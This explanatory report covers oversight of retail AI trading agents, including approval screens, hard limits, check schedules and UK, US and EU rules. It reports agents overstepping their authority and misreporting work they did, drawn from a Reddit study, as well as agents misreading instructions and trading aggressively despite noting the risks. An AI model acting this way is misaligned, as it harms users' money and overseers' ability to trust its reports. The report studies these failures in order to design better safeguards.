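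The automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to users, the best possible result in this design, but users still approved almost half of them. A broker's checker could therefore flag every questionable trade and still protect customers poorly if they usually approve what it flags.

An investor's instruction to "ask me before buying anything risky" is an "ask" rule, while "never put more than 20% of the account in one company" is a firm rule that the agent can apply without asking. People may avoid firm rules because they can't foresee what a rule will block. Every private-information action in Yan's simulation was overreach, so "never" would have stopped all of them without blocking any legitimate action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Yan suggests previewing the kinds of action that a rule would send back to the user. A trading app could also apply a proposed rule to the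 agent's past orders and show which ones the rule would have stopped.

### Limits that the agent cannot exceed

A limit on a settings page may be a hard limit or only an instruction to the language model. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had both kinds of limit. For 21 days, AI agents traded real money for 3,505 users in a market of 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that trade mainly on jokes and online attention. Users could pause their agents but couldn't pick individual trades.

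The system enforced a maximum trade size, a list of permitted coins and a limit on how far the price could slip during a trade. It blocked any order that broke these rules, whatever the model wrote. The agents also couldn't withdraw users' money. Users could set five sliders for preferences such as trading activity and appetite for risk, but these only changed the text the model received. In tests before the launch, agents with the activity slider at its highest setting traded less than agents with it in the middle. The developers fixed this by rewording the instructions.

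*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that 16% of those users' accounts ended in profit and that the median account lost about half its value. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees and memecoins are extremely volatile, so these losses are weak evidence about agents that buy ordinary shares. But they show that a user can lose a lot of money without the agent exceeding any limit.

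In a second system, the laboratory's agents mostly made simulated trades with leverage. Agents sometimes wrote down how far the price could move before the exchange would close their position at a loss. Writing this down didn't make them more cautious. They took positions of the same size as the other agents, and the exchange closed 5.8% of their positions at a loss, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues think that agents tended to mention the figure when they were already trading aggressively. A warning on an approval screen might still help the person reading it, but making an agent write one doesn't replace a limit.

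In that system, agents that users had initially set to follow price trends, with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum, accounted for 11% of the positions and 62% of these forced closures. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had none in 411 positions. Warning users when they select a combination like this might therefore do more good than warning them about the individual trades that follow.

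The agents also tended to pick assets displayed on their own screens, much as Robinhood's customers were drawn to those on its Top Mover list. The agents' list showed only the three assets that had risen most, and they picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on it. Unlike Robinhood's customers, who could see the list themselves, an agent's user may never see the list that influenced a proposal.

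Other researchers have also moved limits out of the model's instructions. In *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), every order from a prediction-market agent must pass five fixed checks, including caps on each trade and on total exposure, because earlier work found written risk guidance unreliable. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a simulation with 400 agents, combining hard limits with a rules engine that could freeze new orders without waiting for the language model removed the crashes that the agents had caused or made worse. The result held for all three models tested, though only in a simulated market.

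The choice of limit also matters. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several limits a system could enforce, including on the value of an order, a holding's share of the account, the loss in a day and the number of orders in a period. A limit on the number of orders can catch mistakes like the repeated ROAR purchases, which a cap on the value of each order would miss.

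In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) examined 2,627 positions taken by four agents from their own company, Hygentra, which sells agentic trading. About 82% of the trades were simulated. The agents stayed within the limit of five positions in 23 of 24 runs, and 97.5% of the money lost on losing trades fell within the stops, the loss levels at which the system should close a position. But from August 13 to 25, while the company was moving its systems, a configuration setting disabled the automatic stops. A user who relied on the stops instead of watching the agents would have needed an alert that the stops were off.

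### When to ask

In a task with many steps, an app can ask the user to check at the end, after every step or somewhere in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a problem of saving time. Leaving out what happens after the next check, their calculation comes down to:

expected time = time to check + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work)

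Checking an agent's work less often saves time on checks, but an early error can spoil everything that follows. In one of the study's tasks, an agent filled a shopping cart in eight steps and got each step right 87.5% of the time. Its chance of getting the first four steps right was 59%, and its chance of getting all eight right was 34%, so a single check at the end would find an error about two times in three. The study's algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

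Forty-eight people tested the schedule by supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking video game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a check only at the end, and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks. The reduction in time came almost entirely from tasks with early errors, where the checks cut the total time by about 29%. When errors occurred near the end, the checks added 4.5%.

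The experiment didn't test approval of every step, so it doesn't show that fewer checks would be better than approving every step. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. With a more reliable agent, more of the checks would find no errors and the time saved would shrink.

Time is also the wrong measure for trading. An agent can refill a shopping cart in minutes, but a finished trade can't be redone at the old price. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a fuller model could include money and risk, and that some high-stakes actions might need a check no matter how reliable the agent is. For example, if an agent plans to sell five funds and buy five others, the important check comes before the first sale. A standing instruction also needs an early check, before the agent can repeatedly act on a misreading of it.

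People seem to want approval requests most when an action is hard to take back. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks and rate how much they wanted it to ask first. Sending an email to a professor scored highest, at 4.65 out of 5. Checking which version of an assignment to submit scored lower, even though the stakes were higher, but the students could verify the version themselves. The email was both irreversible and visible to someone else, so the study can't show how much each of these affected the rating. Nobody else sees a stock purchase, so investors may feel less strongly about being asked before one.

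### Failures that users may not notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reports of an agent doing a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted these reports into 23 types of failure in seven groups. In the largest group, 29% of the reports, agents kept running without making progress, wasted resources or stopped too early. In another 27%, agents didn't follow instructions or an agreed plan. In 17% the agent misreported something, such as work it had done, and in 16% it misjudged its authority, usually by doing too much without asking. The remaining 11% covered problems such as overconfidence, leaked information and meeting a target without achieving the target's purpose.

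Most of these failures have an obvious equivalent in trading, such as an agent reporting that it sold a stock when the order never went through. The percentages would probably be different in trading, because many of the posts came from coding forums and people post about failures that annoy or surprise them.

The researchers then showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users of agents. These users tended to expect the types they rated as more serious, such as bypassing a security control, to be harder to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did, but this could be misleading, since people can't report failures they never noticed.

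Users were also poor at remembering failures. When asked at the start, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. A broker that only asks customers whether their agent has made mistakes would therefore miss some. Describing possible mistakes, such as repeated purchases or a missed sale, would probably reveal more.

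Mittal and colleagues make untested suggestions for each stage of a task. Before the agent starts, an app could preview the whole task in a "dry run", which for a trading agent might mean a day of simulated trades. While the agent works, the app could organise its actions by the user's goals and flag any change to what the user agreed to, instead of showing a long log. Afterwards, the app could give users evidence from the system rather than the agent's own report. Brokers are well placed to do this because they hold the official record of every trade.

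### A worked approval screen

The experiments suggest what an approval request for a stock order might contain. Suppose a $10,000 account holds $6,000 in cash, $1,000 in ROAR and $3,000 in other shares. The user has told the agent, "Buy promising technology companies, but be careful. I need half of this money in March." The agent now proposes to buy another $2,000 of ROAR.

| | Bare prompt | Prompt with consequences |
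|---|---|---|
| **Order** | Buy $2,000 of ROAR? | Buy 40 shares of ROAR at about $50 each, $2,000 in total? |
| **After the trade** | | ROAR: $3,000, or 30% of your account (now $1,000). Cash: $4,000 (now $6,000). |
| **Your instructions** | | "…be careful. I need half of this money in March." |
| **Possible loss** | | If ROAR fell 30%, you would lose $600 on this order and $900 on all your ROAR shares. You could lose the full $3,000. |
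| **Can you undo it?** | | Nothing happens until you answer. After the purchase, you can only sell at the market price, which may be lower. |

*This design is an inference from experiments on other kinds of agent. No one has tested it with investors.*

Nothing in the bare prompt looks wrong. To spot the problem, the user would have to remember the instruction and the cash balance, then work out that the order leaves $4,000 in cash when they need $5,000 in March. The fuller prompt puts those facts together but, like the consequence screen in the experiment, leaves the user to decide whether the order fits the instruction. A blunter line such as "This leaves $1,000 less in cash than you need in March" might work better for someone in a hurry, but it would be harmful if the software had misunderstood the instruction.

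The broker should fill in the screen from its own records, because an agent that has misread the instruction may also describe the order misleadingly. Robinhood's trade preview already returns some warnings to the agent, so part of the work would be passing such information on to the user. The broker would also have to choose what price fall to use in the loss line. A broker that earns money from trades might be tempted to use 5%, which would make the same order look much safer.

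If the user had set a minimum cash balance of $5,000 as a hard limit, the broker could have blocked the order without showing any screen. The screen is more useful for questions that a fixed limit can't settle, such as whether putting 30% of the account in one company counts as careful. It still wouldn't show whether ROAR is a good investment or which other companies the agent considered. People could also start scrolling past five lines of text on a phone, especially if the app showed them for every $20 purchase.

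A broker could test the design by randomly assigning volunteers to one of the two prompts and having them review simulated orders, a few of which conflict with their instructions. It should count both the bad orders people approve and the good ones they refuse. If the difference were as large as the one between the ordinary prompt and the consequence screen, about 40 people per prompt, each reviewing one bad order, would usually be enough to detect it. To tell whether the arrangement matters or only the extra facts, the broker would need another version that lists the same facts without connecting them. If the two versions with the same facts differed by about 8 percentage points, as they did in the experiment, the broker would need roughly 460 people per version.

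## What financial rules require of firms that offer agents

No rule in the UK, the US or the EU expressly requires a broker to show that customers actually supervise their AI agents. The UK's Consumer Duty comes closest, because it makes firms test whether customers can make informed decisions and then monitor the customers' outcomes. In the US, a firm's obligations depend largely on whether an agent's output counts as a recommendation, which regulators haven't settled. In the EU, the AI Act's article on human oversight doesn't appear to cover retail trading agents, but older investment rules may treat an agent that trades on its own as a portfolio manager.

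Some of these rules govern the interface, meaning what the app shows and encourages, and others govern the quality of advice. Where neither kind applies, the law mostly comes into play after a loss, and brokers' terms generally make the customer bear it.

### The UK's Consumer Duty

The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. It also requires them to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial goals.

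This covers the interface as well as the product. Under the FCA's guidance, a firm acts in bad faith if, for example, it exploits customers' emotions or behavioural biases (predictable errors of judgment) to create demand for a product. A points scheme like the one in the FCA's experiment could therefore breach the Duty even though customers chose every trade. A nightly message urging customers to let their agent trade without approval could also breach it. But the same message might inform some customers and tempt others, so exploitation would be hard to show without data on how customers respond.

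Trading apps must also design and test their services so that customers can make "effective, timely and properly informed investment decisions", as the FCA put it when it published the experiment. Firms must then monitor the results, including for vulnerable customers. The Duty doesn't set a particular test or pass mark for agents, so a broker could test whether people understand the set-up page without checking whether they notice a bad trade.

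*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the FCA's Board in July 2026, is the fullest official discussion of agents in UK retail finance, though it is not FCA policy. It describes five roles a person can have: operating an AI tool, working alongside it, taking its advice, approving its actions, or observing while it acts within agreed limits. The Duty applies straightforwardly to the first three. It becomes harder to apply as people hand more over to the agent, because the agent may make thousands of small decisions and customers may not know about harm until it has happened.

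Mills warns that "one-off consent may prove insufficient for ongoing autonomous action". This concern applies to plan approval, since a customer who approves a plan in January may have forgotten its terms or lost their job by June. Mills expects a shift towards ongoing mandates that have set limits and can be revoked, with records of what the agent was authorised to do and what it did under that authority.

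Firms that responded to the Mills Review wanted to know how to apply the existing rules and did not ask for new ones. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Duty will not change, and the FCA is expected to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. The FCA will also review which activities it regulates (its "regulatory perimeter") within three to six months.

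If a customer connects an outside agent to a UK broker and the agent misreads an instruction, the FCA's Consumer Duty covers the broker but may not cover the AI company behind the model. About 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial advice, Mills reports, and few realise that the usual routes to compensation won't apply. A customer can complain about a regulated firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation, but the FCA did not give customers a right to sue over a breach of the Duty itself.

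### When an agent's output is a recommendation

Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required US brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when they recommend a security or an investment strategy. It doesn't apply when a broker only carries out a customer's orders. Recommendations bring obligations on disclosure, care and conflicts of interest, as Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) explains.

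If the 26 ROAR purchases were the broker's recommendations, the broker would need a reasonable basis for believing that the whole series wasn't excessive, even if each purchase looked sensible alone. It would have no such duty if they were simply the customer's orders.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, decides whether a communication is a recommendation case by case, without a bright-line test. It considers whether the communication could reasonably be seen as a call to action, and the more closely the communication is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. An agent told to "buy $200 of Ford stock" makes no recommendation, but one asked to find a promising technology company picks the stock itself. If a broker's human employee did that for a customer, it would very probably be a recommendation.

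Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice. The company compares the situation to customers asking the internet or a friend.

The comparison works best for outside agents, because the customer picks the agent, another company builds it, and the broker doesn't control what it suggests. For years, brokers have also let customers connect their own trading software without being responsible for its strategy.

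The comparison to a friend or a web page works less well for the agent inside Robinhood's app. Robinhood chooses which models to offer, supplies their tools and may earn money when they trade. The agent can access the customer's account and place orders in it, which a friend usually can't do. Its suggestions can also draw on the customer's own holdings, which makes them far more tailored than a web page. Robinhood could reply that the customer starts the conversation and that another company's model picks the stock. That argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if Robinhood had less say over which models customers can use.

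Turning off approvals raises a different legal question. An agent that buys without asking acts more like a manager with discretion (authority to choose trades for someone else) than like someone recommending trades, because the user no longer accepts or rejects each one. US law generally requires people who are paid to give investment advice to register as investment advisers, who owe their clients duties of care and loyalty. Brokers are exempt when their advice is incidental to brokerage and they charge nothing extra for it, but the SEC said in 2019 that unlimited discretion over an account falls outside the exemption.

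Even if an agent does give advice, it isn't clear who the adviser would be. It could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell. They say the SEC may end up deciding case by case, with years of litigation.

According to Pratt's *The AI Adviser Paradox*, the crypto exchange Coinbase has registered a subsidiary as an investment adviser for an AI-powered advice service. The service has no discretion, so customers make the final decisions. The registration shows that a firm can offer AI advice under the existing rules, but not that Robinhood has to register, since a firm may register out of caution or because it wants to sell advice.

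In a letter of June 23, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, and when an agent's developer would have to register. They also asked whether the SEC had required safeguards such as funding limits, order limits, approval procedures or transaction logs. They requested answers by July 31, but *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no public reply by August 13.

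The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has argued against a wholly new regime for AI. The areas he has named for possible rulemaking include how the definition of a broker applies to software-based trading interfaces, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. The law sorts firms into categories such as brokers and exchanges, but a single piece of software can now do several of these jobs, as Atkins (2026) points out in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He was talking about blockchain systems, but an agent that researches, chooses and trades raises a similar problem.

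### Two attempts to regulate the app itself

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have applied to an app's design even when the broker made no recommendation. It covered technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, from AI models to the features of a trading app. Firms would have had to test this technology for conflicts of interest, then eliminate or neutralise, not just disclose, any that put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's.

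Critics, including SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, objected that the definition was broad enough to cover ordinary tools such as spreadsheets. They also objected to abandoning disclosure, which lets investors judge a conflict for themselves. The first objection was strong, but the second is weaker for app design, because Robinhood users' purchases followed the Top Mover list's size cutoff even though the company had disclosed it.

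The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others, about a year before brokers began opening accounts to agents. Foster and Sherman want the SEC to return to the issues the proposal raised. Adopting the old text wouldn't have solved the oversight problem. It might have caught an agent designed to suggest frequent trades because trades earn the broker money. But an agent can misread "every time" without any conflict of interest, and the proposal didn't require firms to check whether customers would notice the mistake.

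In December 2020, Massachusetts's securities regulator brought an administrative case accusing Robinhood of using game-like app features and lists of popular stocks to push inexperienced customers into trading. One customer with no investing experience had made more than 12,700 trades in about six months. The state had recently adopted a rule that required brokers to act as fiduciaries, putting the customer's interests first, when they gave advice or recommendations.

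Robinhood replied that its customers made their own decisions and that it made no recommendations. It also challenged the rule in court and won at first, but the state's highest court upheld the rule in August 2023. In January 2024 Robinhood settled for $7.5 million and agreed to change its engagement features, including celebratory images tied to how often customers traded. The settlement also covered a separate data breach, so the $7.5 million was not solely for the app's design.

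Because the parties settled, no court decided whether a list of popular stocks can be a recommendation. A ruling would have been useful guidance on agents, whose proposals are more personal than a list that everyone sees. The case shows that a state can get a broker to change its screens without a national rule on app design. Reuters (2025) reported that the same regulator, Bill Galvin, opened an investigation in 2025 into Robinhood's prediction markets, which he called "just another gimmick".

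### FINRA's guidance to brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, applies its existing rules to AI. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, reminds firms that they need a reasonably designed system for supervising their business, whatever technology they use. It suggests that they consider where a human should oversee an agent and how to track and restrict the agent's actions.

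Ruppert writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that FINRA has seen brokers begin to explore AI agents, including ones that execute trades, but he states that his post creates no new requirements. According to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), FINRA had not begun writing AI-specific rules by July 2026, but it had told firms to expect more guidance and eventually rules.

FINRA's latest guidance, published on December 7, is more cautious about trading. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping detailed logs and making clear who can shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems.

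Taken literally, that last suggestion would rule out the product that several brokers now sell. But it is meant for firms that use AI, and an outside agent that a customer connects isn't obviously the firm's. Robinhood's in-app agent is harder to classify, because the broker provides it and the customer directs it. If FINRA treats it as the firm's own agent, Robinhood will have to explain why it departs from the guidance.

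### The EU's investment rules and the AI Act

The EU's main investment law, MiFID II, has applied since 2018 and requires more of a firm the more the firm decides for the customer. A broker that carries out a customer's own order for ordinary listed shares has little to check. For complex products, the broker must ask about the customer's knowledge and experience, and warn them if the product seems inappropriate. A firm that gives personal advice or manages a portfolio must assess whether the investments suit the customer's goals, finances and ability to bear losses, and automating the service doesn't reduce that responsibility.

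MiFID II defines portfolio management as managing investments with discretion, under a mandate from the client, which seems to describe an AI agent trading alone. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, generally treats copy trading as portfolio management when trades go through without any action by the customer. By analogy, a broker whose own agent trades without approval would probably be managing a portfolio. A fixed instruction to buy an index fund every month probably wouldn't count, because it leaves the agent nothing to decide. An agent from another company is a harder case, because the broker may exercise no discretion and the AI company may have no licence to manage anyone's money.

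If the agent counts as a portfolio manager, the firm must also tell a retail client when the portfolio has fallen by 10% since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%. On a €1,250 account, the first warning would come after a loss of €125. The firm must send it by the end of the business day, which may be too late for an agent that trades every minute.

This distinction gives approval requests legal value regardless of how well they work. If a customer taps "approve" before each order, the broker can argue that the customer made the decision. The tap has the same legal effect however carefully the customer reviewed the order. In Anthropic's coding test, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

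Article 14 of the AI Act addresses oversight much more directly. The people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. But the article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The financial uses in that class are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, so trading for a retail customer isn't covered.

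Even if the EU added trading agents to the list, the customer would not have the duties of a "deployer", because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 14 would still affect how the provider designed the agent, but no organisation would have to assign a trained person to oversee it, whereas a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must do so.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules on listed uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest. The delay does not affect a trading agent that falls outside the list, though two other parts of the Act could apply to it. Since February 2025, the Act has banned manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, a threshold that a pushy notification is unlikely to meet. Since August 2026, providers have also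 had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI.

### Who bears the loss

The disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all put the risk of investment decisions on the customer, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026). The article considers what would happen if a customer's agent made an error like that of Lobstar Wilde, an AI trading bot. In February 2026 the bot tried to send a stranger a small tip in crypto and sent its entire holdings, which it said were worth about $250,000. It wasn't connected to a brokerage account.

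The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash, when a US broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It doesn't cover losses from a bad trade in an account at a solvent broker.

Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, explains that a broker's terms also determine which instructions bind the customer. Robinhood treats an agent's investment decisions as the user's own, so an order can bind the customer even if it exceeded their instructions to the agent. Credit cards are a partial exception in the US, where the law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But someone who gave an agent permission to spend may struggle to convince the card company that a purchase was unauthorised.

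US securities law voids any agreement to waive its requirements, so these disclaimers can't remove a best-interest duty where a broker owes one. They matter most where no such duty applies, which is why so much money depends on the dispute over what counts as a recommendation.

A contract also cannot settle who has broken the law. Spoofing, for instance, means misleading other traders by placing orders with the intent to cancel them. The Husch Blackwell lawyers say it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent places and cancels orders by its own logic.

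Firms have a serious argument for leaving losses with customers. Suppose ROAR falls by 10% after the 26 purchases. The customer loses $260 instead of the $10 a single purchase would have lost, so the misreading cost $250. If ROAR had risen by 10%, the same misreading would have earned an extra $250, and hardly anyone would have complained. If a broker refunded every such loss, customers would keep the gains from vague instructions while the broker covered the losses. Adults who understand the risk and deposit $500 to experiment don't obviously need protection from the result. UK law also requires the FCA to take account of the principle that consumers should be responsible for their own decisions.

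Critics answer that holding customers responsible is fair only if they have a workable way to oversee their agents. Robinhood itself warns that agents may be hard to monitor in real time. Making a sleeping customer bear the loss doesn't prevent the next error. The broker could hold a duplicate order until the customer confirms it, probably at very little cost, but it has less reason to build that check if it never pays for the mistake.

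The critics are right about errors that the broker can prevent more easily than the customer, and the firms are right about ordinary market losses. It would make sense to divide losses by cause, so that a customer who asked for ROAR bears the fall in its price, and the broker pays if its spending limit or stop button fails. The misread instruction falls between these cases, because the customer wrote an ambiguous sentence, the AI company's model misinterpreted it, and the broker accepted 26 orders. Deciding such a case would require a record of the instruction and of each action. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reports that Robinhood says its comparisons of the two will help resolve disputes, but this does not commit it to refunds.

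### Rules that could require proof of supervision

| Rule | Evidence a regulator could ask for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| UK Consumer Duty | Tests of whether customers understand the mandate and notice bad orders | The FCA hasn't specified such tests for agents |
| US best-interest and adviser duties | The firm's basis for believing the trades served the customer | The output must count as a recommendation or advice |
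| FINRA's supervision rule | Logs, limits and tests of the agent | It concerns supervision by the firm |
| MiFID II suitability rules | An assessment that the strategy suits the customer | The firm must be advising or managing a portfolio |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Proof that people can understand, override and stop the system | Trading agents aren't on the high-risk list |

*The middle column is an inference from what each rule requires. No regulator is known to have made these demands about retail trading agents.*

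The Consumer Duty is the only rule that could plausibly lead a regulator to ask how closely customers watch an agent without first deciding whether the agent gives advice. The FCA could ask a broker what share of customers spotted a planted error in a simulated account, and whether inexperienced customers did worse. Login counts or approval rates alone should not be enough to show that a firm meets the Duty's standard of properly informed decisions.

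The suitability and best-interest rules also protect customers by making the firm responsible for the quality of the trades, so less depends on whether the customer catches a bad one. For someone who uses an agent because they lack the time or knowledge to invest, this protection may help more than another approval request. It would also cost more to provide, and brokers might respond by offering agents only to wealthier customers or by limiting the agents to simple funds.
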